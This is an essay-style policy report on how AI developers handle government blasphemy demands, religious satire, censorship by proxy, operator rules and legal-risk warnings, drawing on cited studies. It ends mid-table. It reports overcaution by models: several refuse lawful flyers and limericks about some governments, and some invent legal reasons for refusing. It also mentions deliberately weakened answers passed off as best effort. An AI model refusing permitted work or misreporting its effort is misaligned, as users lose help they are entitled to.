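An answer that a model hasn't written yet has no fixed wording or URL, so an order to stop insulting the Prophet would describe a category of answers, and the developer would have to guess its limits. The category might include a historian's discussion of Aisha's age, a plot summary of *Innocence of Muslims* or an accurate quotation from an early Islamic source. A company facing a ban would probably interpret the order broadly. Faruk Çayır, a Turkish lawyer quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, warns that trying to keep AI systems from answering questions on certain subjects could amount to preventive censorship.

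A developer could add a filter for users in Turkey, but people can rephrase a question or ask it in another language, and a model may answer the same question differently each time, so the filter would miss some insults and block some harmless answers. Under Article 8/A, a judge can order a block on an entire site if blocking individual addresses can't prevent the violation. An official who kept finding new insults could argue that only a full block would work.

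Training the model to avoid the subject might prevent more insults, but it would also extend Turkey's restriction to every other country, which the Oversight Board calls censorship by proxy. A developer should therefore ask the authority to list specific outputs, and treat any demand to change the model as a separate and much larger one.

Government demands are easier to handle for Grok's public replies than for private chats, because X can hide a reply after an order identifies it. A private chat usually involves no public post to hide unless the user publishes the answer, and then the government can send its demand to the platform that hosts the post.

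### What companies owe users

Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should comply with applicable laws. When those laws conflict with human rights, companies should also, as the Oversight Board notes, "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights." The UN's commentary adds that companies should respect those principles as far as circumstances allow and be able to show their efforts. These standards don't require a company to break the law, but they rule out complying with a government demand beyond what the law requires.

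The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, has turned the same idea into practical guidelines. Members should ask governments to put demands in writing, state the legal basis and name the official responsible. They should interpret demands narrowly, ask for changes to overbroad ones or challenge them in court, and tell users which authority ordered a restriction. The guidelines were a response to demands on internet and telecom companies, so applying them to a model requires some inference, though the Board points AI companies to them.

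Suppose a chatbot writes a poem mocking Muhammad, a user posts it on a social network, and a country's telecom regulator emails the chatbot's developer about it. The regulator wants the poem taken down and the chatbot never to write anything similar.

### Finding out who is asking, and why

The developer should first ask which office is making the demand, under which law, about exactly which text, and whether a court has approved it. TikTok did something similar in Pakistan after learning from a news report of complaints about blasphemous videos. It invited the telecom regulator to report the specific material and said it was awaiting a response, according to Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site. Twitter, by contrast, hid posts in 2014 before deciding that Pakistan's requests needed clarification.

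A government may not answer questions about its demand. In September 2026, Turkey blocked the X account of Yaman Akdeniz, the law professor who had publicized the Grok order. Bianet's *Turkey blocks X account of rights advocate monitoring online censorship* (2026) quotes him as saying that he didn't know which decision had led to the block or what the grounds were.

The developer then has to separate binding orders from requests, and officials other than judges can issue binding orders. Under Article 8/A, the head of Turkey's telecom regulator can order a block at the request of the presidency or a ministry, and companies have four hours to comply. The regulator has 24 hours to submit the order to a judge, who has another 48 hours to rule. A developer may therefore have to act before any court has reviewed the order, so it is worth preparing a procedure in advance.

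Political pressure can look like an order. Nover's *A warning from India* describes an Indian technology minister's response to a screenshot in which Google's Gemini chatbot said that some experts consider Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. The minister declared publicly that the answer violated India's internet rules and criminal code. That was a threat, but a social media post doesn't oblige a company to retrain its model. If an answer is inaccurate, the developer should correct it for that reason and record the government's complaint separately.

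A regulator can also skip the legal process by reporting an answer as a violation of the company's own rules. The company may then remove the answer without counting the report as a government request. The Board has recommended that Meta publish separate numbers for government requests based on Meta's rules and those based on national law. AI developers need to make the same distinction, since an official's complaint could otherwise enter the training process as ordinary user feedback.

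### Comparing the demand with human rights

The developer should next apply the tests from General Comment 34 and the Rabat Plan. The poem insults a revered figure but doesn't call for hatred or violence against Muslims, so a law banning it conflicts with human-rights standards. If the regulator had instead complained about a post accusing a named neighbor of blasphemy, the developer should have acted even without an order.

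A demand can also conflict with the country's own constitution. Turkey's Constitutional Court has held that Article 8/A covers only material that is unlawful on its face and clearly threatens public order. İFÖD, which campaigns against the article, found that lower-court judges had not applied this test in any of the 1,388 decisions it identified from 2020 through 2025. An order issued without applying the test may still be binding, but the company has grounds to appeal it.

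A company can use this comparison to decide how hard to resist a demand, but not, by itself, to decide whether to comply. The comparison also helps the company decide whether to describe its compliance as a safety measure or as something a government forced on it. For the poem, the honest description is that a government forced the company to comply.

### Limiting what the company does

The poem is on a social network, so the narrowest effective measure is for that network to hide it in the country concerned, which doesn't require the developer to change the model. If an order binds the developer directly, the developer could stop the chatbot from reproducing that poem for users there. Blocking the whole subject would restrict far more, even in one country.

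Asking for a narrower order sometimes works. In December 2025 a Turkish court blocked Armut.com, a marketplace for local services, because of a single advertisement for an unauthorized ambulance. The site objected, and five days later the court lifted the block because it could have blocked only the page with the advertisement. İFÖD presents this as an exception, but filing an objection takes a company little effort.

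Any restriction also needs an end date or a review date. A developer that voluntarily restricts a subject during a riot can make the filter expire after two weeks unless someone decides to renew it. It can't simply let a filter required by a binding order expire, but it can set a date to check whether the order still applies and remove the filter if it doesn't. Without such a date, a temporary filter may stay in place because nobody remembers why it exists.

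### Telling users and the public

The Oversight Board asks AI companies to give users "clear and specific notice" when a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure, even if informal, affects an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. For example, a user might read that a court in Ankara has barred the service from showing this answer in Turkey. The app should display fixed wording instead of the model's own explanation, and a person should check that wording first to avoid an error like YouTube's 2012 notice in Egypt.

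Operators need this information too. A school using the model can't explain a refusal to students if the developer never told the school about the government's order.

The developer should then publish the demand where the law allows. In August 2026, X blocked users in Turkey from seeing the account of jailed Istanbul mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu's presidential candidacy office. It posted a copy of the court order and challenged it in court, according to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu's candidacy account* (2026). Posting the order was an improvement on X's practice in 2025, when İFÖD criticized the company for not passing orders on to the users they affected. The case was political, but publishing the order and challenging it would also work in a religious case.

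The Board wants AI companies to disclose government demands about training, fine-tuning and reviews before release, as well as demands about finished models. A restriction added during training doesn't remove any existing post, so users, journalists and courts would have little chance of discovering it unless the company disclosed it.

Published numbers are useful only if the categories are clear. Meta restricted more than 2,500 posts in Pakistan in the second half of 2023 after the telecom regulator reported them as illegal, according to the Oversight Board. That total covers other alleged violations as well as blasphemy and "anti-religious sentiment", so it isn't a count of religious cases. It also leaves out posts that Meta removed under its own rules after a government complaint. Google's transparency report is more helpful here because it lists religious offense as a separate reason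 for removal requests.

The Pakistani regulator's own figures are much larger. It told a court it had processed 110,862 links related to blasphemy, of which 90,976, or 82 percent, were blocked, according to State of Children's *PTA blocks 1.07m 'objectionable' web links*. The share was 99 percent for pornography. Platforms may resist blasphemy complaints more often, although technical problems could also explain some of the difference. Neither set of figures covers answers from AI models. A developer starting its own report could count religious demands separately and state whether it hid an output, added a filter or changed the model.

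Developers should never voluntarily comply with some demands. For example, a regulator may ask them to identify the user whose prompt produced the poem. In Pakistan, answering could expose that user to a death sentence, a far greater harm than hiding the poem. Developers can reduce this danger beforehand by keeping less information about users and storing it outside countries that prosecute blasphemy.

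### The cost of refusing

When a platform refuses a government order, its users can lose the whole service. In February 2023, Pakistan's telecom regulator slowed Wikipedia for 48 hours because it had not removed material the regulator considered blasphemous. The regulator had issued a notice and offered a hearing, according to ProPakistani's *PTA Limits Wikipedia's Services For Not Blocking Sacrilegious Content* (2023). The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, replied that it didn't decide what the encyclopedia included, as The Standard reported. Pakistan then blocked the site, but the prime minister ordered it restored within days. Turkey's 2017 block of Wikipedia, over alleged praise of terrorism, lasted more than two and a half years.

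Cooperation doesn't guarantee access either. Turkey blocked the gaming platform Roblox in 2024 over alleged child exploitation. In May 2025, Roblox set up a Turkish company with 35 million lira in capital, but the block lasted until June 2026. But for almost a year X did not enforce the September 2025 order against Grok's account, and Turkey did not carry out its threat of a full ban. X was obeying many other Turkish orders at the time, which may be why the government tolerated this refusal.

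Local employees may face more personal consequences. In January 2026, India's technology ministry gave X's chief compliance officer 72 hours to report on sexual images made with Grok. In its notice, the ministry threatened legal consequences for the platform, its "responsible officers" and users, according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology orders X to remove obscene content*. A similar threat over blasphemy could put an employee in danger from a mob as well as a court. Before a crisis, developers should decide where to place staff and make sure that nobody in a high-risk country can change the model. If employees are already there and can't leave, protecting them is a good reason to hide a listed post while the company appeals.

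An appeal can fail. X lost its challenge to India's Sahyog portal, a government system for sending takedown notices to platforms. The court held that X, as an American company, could not claim the free-speech rights in India's constitution, according to Inforrm's *Global Freedom of Expression Columbia University newsletter 27 November 2025* (2025). An Indian user whose speech the government restricted might have a stronger claim, so companies have a practical reason to notify users promptly.

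The Indian court also said that companies can't obey the law in one jurisdiction and flout it in another. This is a fair criticism of a company that obeys every American order and treats foreign ones as optional. YouTube, for example, removed *Innocence of Muslims* worldwide when an American court ordered it to. Companies should apply the same procedure to every country, including the United States, and resist any order that is broader than necessary.

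When companies routinely carry out orders quickly, a government has little reason to limit them. İFÖD counted Article 8/A blocks against 20 X accounts in 2024 and 995 in 2025, though protests after İmamoğlu's arrest explain much of that rise. From September through November 2026, Turkish orders targeted at least 4,947 accounts, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it covers a second article of the internet law and includes some gambling and obscenity cases. In October 2026, 21 organizations urged platforms to resist such orders, as Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reported.

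A developer can reasonably hide a public post in one country if a binding order names the post and refusing would probably endanger staff or shut down the service. It should refuse to retrain its model to satisfy a blasphemy law, even if it can then no longer operate in that country. Losing the model would seriously harm people there who rely on it for schoolwork or medical information. But retraining would restrict users everywhere, and other governments could then ask for the same treatment.

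A filter covering a whole subject in one country is harder to judge. It might be worth accepting for a short time if the alternative is losing the service, as long as users know about the filter and the company is fighting the order. It would be much harder to justify if it kept people from explaining their own faith. In Pakistan, for example, the law forbids Ahmadis from calling themselves Muslims, and a filter based on that law could stop an Ahmadi student from getting help with an essay about what her family believes.

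## Adjusting for country, language and service

A model can end up enforcing a country's speech laws even if that country's government never contacts the developer. The Oversight Board found that ten commercial models refused requests to criticize repressive governments more than twice as often as requests to criticize free ones, although the requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal. Before a developer adds rules for particular countries, languages or services, it needs to know how its model already treats them differently.

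### The Oversight Board's experiment

The Board ran its tests in March 2026 on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and published the results in July. It chose five "restrictive" jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The five "permissive" ones, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them, were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

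In each jurisdiction the Board picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It then sent every model seven requests about each target:

- **Critical material:** a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- **Yes-or-no opinions:** whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it.
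- **Violence:** an argument that violence against the target is justified, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

The Board repeated each request five times to allow for variation in the responses. That made 14,000 requests, of which 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. Automatic classifiers sorted these into refusals and answers, and agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate test sample.

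Models refused 14 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent of those about restrictive ones. Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. Models refused 41 percent of opinion requests in both groups, and they refused 94 percent of violent requests about permissive jurisdictions and 92 percent of those about restrictive ones.

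The Board estimated that the odds of refusing critical material were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, after adjusting for differences among models, jurisdictions and targets. The estimate's range is wide, from 2.75 to 27, probably because the Board compared only ten places.

The averages also hide large differences between models, as these refusal rates for flyers and limericks show:

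| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These rates come from the text of the Board's study. One of its tables gives different rates for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, apparently because of swapped labels. The numbers match if the Gemini label is swapped with the DeepSeek label and the two GPT labels are swapped with each other.

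Only one of the two Gemini models had the gap. Google makes both, so a company-wide rule about these governments would not easily explain it. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, refusing nearly a quarter of the requests about each.

### Why the models may have refused

Speech laws don't fully explain the pattern. Taiwan protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other permissive jurisdictions. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested about President Erdoğan, even though Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Some models may have learned to treat certain subjects as sensitive, regardless of what the law forbids.

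Freedom House, which rates political freedom, classes all five restrictive countries as "not free" and all five permissive ones as "free." The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of speech laws from the effects of other things that authoritarian governments have in common.

The wording of the flyer request may also have contributed. It began "There is a protest in" and named the jurisdiction, which could reasonably imply that someone would hand out the flyer in Saudi Arabia and might go to prison for it. Models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits that explanation. But the limerick request mentioned no protest, and the Board found models were also less likely to write limericks about restrictive jurisdictions.

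The Board treats the models' own explanations as clues at best, and they don't settle the question. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation for one refusal was Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, although nothing in the request suggested that the user was Thai. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the models that cited a policy against criticizing leaders, but it wrote all five flyers about King Charles III while refusing all five about China's President Xi Jinping and all five about the Thai king.

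Inventing a reason for a refusal can do more harm than giving none. If a model wrongly tells an Australian that the law forbids a joke about the Buddha, she may believe it and drop the joke, even though only that one model has declined to write it.

### Restrictions that cross borders

Censorship by proxy, the spread of a country's speech restrictions to users abroad, can happen without anyone intending it. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Suzor, one of the Board members behind the study, says that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects.

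The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia and can't get a model to help with their flyers. The example plausibly extends the results, but the Board didn't test it. A Brisbane organizer would probably mention that the protest was in Brisbane, which might make a model more willing to help.

Commentators have questioned the study's influence more than its findings. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board has no formal way to change AI companies' policies and has long wanted to extend its work beyond Meta. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, thinks the findings deserve serious attention but stresses that their cause is unresolved. The companies have added little, and several didn't immediately reply to the Associated Press's request for comment,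 according to Tang (2026) in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

Meta had no role in the research, though its funding of the Board through an independent trust could raise doubts about a study that includes a Meta model. The results were also unfavorable to that model, Llama 4 Maverick, which refused 30 percent of the flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions and none of those about permissive ones.

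For a policy on religious offense, the study's biggest limit is its subject, because a model that won't mock the Thai king might readily mock the Buddha, or the reverse. The Board also wrote its prompts only in English, never varied the user's location, and tested the underlying models, which developers have since replaced, instead of the apps people use. The figures are a good reason to test current models for religious censorship by proxy, but they don't reliably show how much there is.

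One test would ask a model for a joke about a prophet for a comedy night in Brisbane, then repeat the request for a comedy night in Lahore, and then again without naming a place. If the model refuses the Brisbane version, concern for the comedian's legal safety can't justify the refusal.

### The same question in another language

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied how the language of a request affects the answer. They gave 14 models the request "Tell me about" with the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 responses were refusals, but these were unevenly spread.

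Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek in Arabic. Some of these refusals may have been harmless, since the count includes answers in which a model said it didn't know the person.

Noels and colleagues also looked for "soft censorship," in which a model answers but leaves out something important. They counted an omission when, for example, a model failed to mention a crime that at least 80 percent of the models had attributed to the person in question. Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions about them, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed. The method is biased because most of the models that set the standard were Western, so it may overstate omissions by the others.

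Training data could produce such differences without any rule from a developer. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this might happen in China. They compared a large public collection of Chinese web text with articles the state had scripted or selected, and found extensive overlap in 3.1 million documents. That was 1.64 percent of the collection, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share rose to almost 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the training data.

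The researchers then gave an older open model, Llama 2, extra training on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction. This difference suggests that state control makes a model's Chinese answers more positive, beyond any effect of people who write in Chinese simply liking China more.

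Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report that nine people, comparing answers without knowing which language each had come from, rated the Chinese one as more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. That result is a correlation, and such effects are hard to separate because, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains, a model's region of origin influences its training data, languages and moderation rules all at once.

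Messing, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, repeated its main tests on current models and found that every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues tested only states, but they write that their argument applies to any large institution that can make its text easily available, including religious denominations. In a country with a blasphemy law, religious bodies can publish freely while their critics stay quiet or write abroad in another language. Training data drawn from that country's web pages would contain plenty of devotional writing and little criticism. If someone then asked a model trained on it, in the local language, whether a scripture's account of history was accurate, the model might not refuse but might answer more deferentially than it would in English.

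Developers should therefore compare both the content of a model's answers and how often it refuses in each language. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher quoted by Tang, recommends such multilingual audits. He also suggests that developers not count thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. The same precaution would work for a sermon or religious ruling that hundreds of sites have copied.

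### Four ways to set the rule

A developer can apply one rule worldwide, vary it by the user's location, vary it by language, or let operators decide. Two users show what can go wrong. One is a comedian who grew up in Karachi, lives in Manchester and writes jokes in Urdu about the religion she left. The other is a Danish novelist spending a week in Istanbul who wants help with a scene in which a character mocks Muhammad.

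**One worldwide rule** treats the two users alike and is the easiest to test and explain. If the developer writes it to satisfy the strictest country, neither user gets any help, and the rule becomes deliberate censorship by proxy. If it allows satire everywhere, both get what they asked for, but the novelist may never learn that Turkey prosecutes people for denigrating religious values. The company also cannot obey a binding order in one country without changing the answer in all of them.

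**A rule based on location** avoids that last problem, and the Oversight Board describes geo-blocking as one of the less restrictive ways platforms have found to comply with bad laws. The comedian can write freely in Manchester. But the novelist loses help with her scene for a week, even though she will publish the book in Copenhagen. The rule also protects people less than it seems to. If the comedian flies to Karachi, the model will stop writing jokes for her, but the old ones will still be on her phone, where the police could find them.

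A request's location can also be unclear. The Board sent its requests from Australia to servers mainly in the United States, and many of the requests concerned Saudi Arabia. A developer that bases a rule on location should use the user's location, which an app can usually estimate from the internet connection, rather than a country named in the request. Even the estimate will be wrong for people who use a virtual private network, which makes a connection seem to come from somewhere else.

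**A rule based on language** is the worst of the four. Under it, a model would refuse the comedian's Urdu jokes in Manchester but allow the same jokes in English from someone in Lahore, where many people write English. Languages rarely match national borders. Waight and colleagues had to limit their 37-country comparison to countries where at least 70 percent of a language's speakers live, which excludes Arabic, English and Spanish. No blasphemy law covers everyone who speaks one of those three languages.

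Language should still affect how a model understands a request. A word may be a slur in one language and an ordinary theological term in another, and a joke may depend on a pun that disappears in translation. A developer needs reviewers who know the language to judge such cases. But once the model has understood the request, the user's language shouldn't change what the rules allow.

**Rules set by operators** can fit a service's purpose much better than a developer's guess about a whole country. A publisher's writing tool could help the novelist wherever she travels, while a travel company's assistant could decline because it handles only bookings. But operators differ in competence and motives. One may ban all religious humor to avoid complaints, and the comedian would have to find another service. Another may be a government ministry, so its preference would be a state restriction.

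A workable approach starts with a worldwide default that permits satire and criticism of religion. Operators can narrow that default for their own services as long as users can find out that they have. The developer uses location only to carry out a binding order or to decide whether to warn someone. The novelist would still get no help if a Turkish order covered her scene, but she and the company could identify the order and challenge it.

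### Schools and congregations

A congregation can reasonably set narrow rules for its AI assistant. A mosque that offers an assistant for prayer times and questions about Islamic law can tell the model to answer from the mosque's school of thought and to decline jokes about the Prophet. A parish can do the same for Catholic teaching. People don't expect a parish newsletter to print attacks on the Mass, and members who want satire can easily use another chatbot.

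The congregation should state its rules accurately. The assistant might say, "This service gives our church's teaching and doesn't write satire." It shouldn't claim that the joke would be illegal or that all AI models refuse such requests. When it presents a disputed doctrine, it should say whose it is. The congregation's authority over its own teaching doesn't extend to attacks on other people, so the developer's limits on incitement and on accusing named people of blasphemy should still apply.

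A member who asks about leaving the faith is a harder case. The assistant can explain why the congregation hopes people will stay. But if the member says that her family may hurt her, the assistant should help her find safety, and its operator should not pass the conversation to clergy or relatives. The developer should build in that protection, because a congregation's leaders may believe they should tell the family.

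Schools have less freedom to limit what an assistant will discuss, because students need to learn about religions they don't follow and arguments they may dislike. Students studying the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in history class need to know what the cartoons showed and why many Muslims objected. A school can reasonably stop its assistant from writing insults for students to send to each other, including insults about a classmate's religion. It should not enforce this with a list of forbidden words, since "blasphemy" and "Muhammad" will appear in ordinary homework.

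A religious school can teach from its own tradition, but its AI assistant should still answer accurately when a student asks what followers of another religion believe or why some people reject religion. If an essay requires the student to present an atheist's argument, the assistant should write a version that an atheist would recognize.

The developer has duties to both kinds of operator. Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles makes companies responsible for addressing human-rights harms that they are directly linked to through their business relationships. The Oversight Board reads this as a duty to help business customers understand when government pressure influences a model's answers. It recommends standard documents such as model cards, which describe a model's design and limits. A school can use these documents to tell whether an odd refusal comes from its own settings or from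 the model.

### Chatbots built for a faith or a country

Some chatbots are designed to follow religious or national norms. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched the Arabic-language Humain Chat in 2025 and promoted it as reflecting Islamic and Middle Eastern values. A version of ChatGPT for one country would raise many of the same issues if it followed that country's customs or speech laws as well as using its language.

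Such products can do a lot of good. A chatbot that handles Arabic dialects and the main schools of Islamic law well can explain a ruling better than a general model trained mostly on English. Many Muslims may also prefer an assistant that speaks of the Prophet respectfully by default. That preference deserves as much respect as a comedian's preference for jokes. Noels and colleagues favor a market with regionally and ideologically diverse models and think strict regulation of AI could itself harm free expression.

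But diversity among chatbots helps users only if they can choose. A Saudi user hasn't chosen a devout chatbot if the government has blocked the alternatives. State ownership also makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot's restrictions reflect the company's idea of good manners or the government's idea of permissible speech. There is much less doubt in China, where regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

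A model can also carry one country's norms into another. The Board ran its DeepSeek tests through Google's cloud, mainly on American servers, yet both DeepSeek models always answered that people should not protest against Chinese government bodies or leaders. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's yes-or-no answers to the three opinion questions favored the Chinese authorities. The Board can't say what caused this, but an Australian company that builds a product on such a model could pass the preference on to customers who don't know about it.

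A developer that wants a devout or national version should therefore put the special rules in the operator's instructions or a separate filter rather than in the underlying model. A mosque in Jakarta can then get respectful language from the same model that a newspaper in Sydney uses without those rules. The developer can still train the model itself on better material in Indonesian or Arabic, because that improves its answers for everyone who asks in those languages.

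Developers should also label restricted services accurately. "An assistant for observant Muslims" describes a service that people can accept or avoid, whereas "a safer ChatGPT" would suggest that ordinary criticism of Islam is dangerous. For a national version, the developer should publish a list of the restricted subjects and state which restrictions the law requires. If a government forbids publishing that list, the developer should be very reluctant to offer the version.

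### Services for children

Age is a better reason than nationality to change how a model writes about religion. A service for eight-year-olds can leave out sexual jokes about prophets for the same reason it leaves out sexual jokes about anyone. It can also explain a massacre or a religious punishment without graphic detail.

An answer for a child should still include the facts. A child who asks why some people got angry about a drawing of Muhammad can learn that many Muslims believe nobody should draw him, that other people think artists should be free to do so, and that some people responded with violence, which was wrong. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children their own rights to seek information and to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, while recognizing that parents may guide them as they grow.

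Teenagers need more freedom than small children, since a sixteen-year-old may be writing satire for a school magazine or quietly doubting the family's religion. A parent can choose an assistant that teaches the family's faith, but the assistant shouldn't pretend that nobody disagrees with that faith. It also shouldn't automatically report a teenager's doubts to a parent, since in some families that could lead to violence.

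A general chatbot often has to guess a user's age, and it will sometimes treat an adult as a child. This does little harm if the restricted version only softens language. It does much more harm if that version refuses to discuss religion, because the adult then loses help with a sermon, a novel or a question about leaving a church. Adults should have a simple way to correct the mistake, preferably without having to provide identity documents.

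### Warning a user of legal danger

When a text could get its own author arrested but harms nobody else, a warning is usually better than a refusal. An adult author can weigh the danger against reasons that the model has little information about. She may already have left the country, intend to publish under another name, or think the risk is worth taking. A refusal takes that decision away from her, and if the only reason given is "sensitivity," she doesn't learn what the danger is.

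Suppose a user in Lahore asks for a satirical poem about Muhammad. The model should warn her before writing anything, because the poem could become evidence as soon as it is in her chat history. The warning could say that Pakistani law punishes insults to the Prophet with death, that courts have relied on messages found on phones, and that deleting a chat may not remove every copy. If she still wants the poem, the model can write it unless a binding order prevents the service from doing so.

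The warning should depend on evidence of where the user is or will be, such as what she says about her home or travel plans, or the app's estimate of her location. The law should be one that authorities enforce and that plausibly covers her request. A warning on every joke about Islam would annoy people in Brisbane and teach people in Lahore to ignore the warnings. It would also unfairly suggest that Muslims everywhere are dangerous.

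The comedian needs no warning while she is writing in Manchester, but if she mentions her flight to Karachi, the model should tell her that the jokes on her phone could put her at risk there. It should give the Danish novelist a short note about Turkish law and then write her scene. Neither warning requires the model to know the user's religion or nationality.

Warnings can also discourage lawful speech. When models in the Oversight Board's experiment answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a government, they mentioned risk in 133 of 232 explanations for restrictive governments and 18 of 145 for permissive ones. Protesting against a restrictive government is risky, but that doesn't mean protesters have no good reasons. A model should keep the two questions separate, for example by telling a user that mocking a cleric may lead to prison without suggesting that the mockery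 is undeserved.

Accuracy is the main practical problem. A model may invent a law and frighten someone out of a harmless request, or miss a real one and give false reassurance. For the countries with the harshest penalties, a developer should have lawyers write and date the warnings, then update them when the law changes. Elsewhere the model can say that it isn't sure and suggest a local lawyer or a free-expression group, though contacting one may also be risky.

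A warning isn't enough when the danger falls on someone who hasn't agreed to it. If the user in Lahore wants to post the poem from her brother's account, the police may arrest him instead, so the model shouldn't help her do that. An AI agent with permission to post should ask for explicit confirmation before it publishes anything that could lead to its user's arrest. A child in a high-risk country may not be able to judge a danger this serious, so the model should explain the law and decline to write the poem.

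## Choosing between explaining, writing and declining

A user in Toronto asks a model for a comic sketch about the Buddha. No government has objected, the sketch is legal where she lives, and it puts nobody in danger. The model still has to choose whether to write it, explain the subject instead, or decline. Developers' published rules partly settle this choice, but they contain very little about religion.

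### What the written rules cover

AI companies publish both usage policies, which cover what customers may do with a model, and behavior documents, which describe how the model should answer. *SpecEval* (2025) contrasts two behavior documents, OpenAI's Model Spec, which gives detailed guidelines, and Anthropic's "constitution", a set of principles used to train its Claude models. Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer one in January 2026.

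*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) found almost no mention of religion in either the Model Spec or the new constitution, so a model has to handle religious requests under rules about hate, controversy or the law.

OpenAI's rules on those subjects mostly favor writing what the user asked for. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, goes through them one by one. The rule against hateful content directed at protected groups covers believers but not doctrines or founders. Under other rules, the model should present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and no topic is off limits.

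OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promises that people can explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI also meant one section of the spec, "Stay in bounds", to contain every reason for refusing. A reviewer who sees a model refuse a joke about Moses can therefore check that section. If no rule there covers the joke, the refusal is a mistake.

The October 2025 version leaves room for blasphemy laws. OpenAI (2025) says that adapting a product such as ChatGPT to a particular place may override only the lowest-ranking rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The company commits to being open about significant changes it makes to its own consumer products because of local laws, but it only encourages operators to do the same.

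Anthropic's 2026 constitution relies more on the model's judgment. It counts it as a failure when the model refuses over unlikely harms or moralizes when nobody asked. It also tells Claude not to give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to have done its best. This matters for satire because a deliberately weak sketch can look like a real attempt.

Usage policies are vaguer. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) collected the terms of eight companies in May and June 2025 for *"That Violates My Policies"*, a report by The Future of Free Speech. Anthropic banned promoting discrimination based on religion "or any other identifying trait". Google banned "hatred or hate speech" without specifying whom the rule protected, though it allowed educational, documentary, scientific and artistic exceptions. Meta indicated what kinds of hate it banned but did not clearly define the protected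 groups. DeepSeek banned "offensive" content, which could cover almost any religious satire. xAI had no hate-speech policy and warned users that they might get crude humor.

The researchers checked whether each policy stated whom it protected, what harm it was meant to prevent, what content it covered and which users were exempt. No company's policy met all four requirements, and only Mistral AI's defined the protected groups precisely. Defining those groups matters most for religious material, because a ban on "hatred" with no stated target could cover a scathing essay on Catholic doctrine as easily as an attack on Catholics.

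xAI got the best score for its terms, partly because the questions about hate-speech rules didn't apply to a company without any. But having no rule doesn't tell users what to expect. In July 2025, after Grok's antisemitic replies, xAI announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posted.

Models also don't always follow the written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts on 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent for compliance and the older GPT-4o scored 72 percent. The test used fewer than three prompts per point, all text-only, so the results are almost no evidence of how the models treat religion and no evidence of how they handle pictures.

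### Arguments and social media posts

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also tested eight models with the same 64 prompts about lawful but divisive views on questions such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's sports. Twenty-four prompts asked what arguments people make for a view, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments.

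| Model | Refused to give arguments | Refused to write posts | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% |
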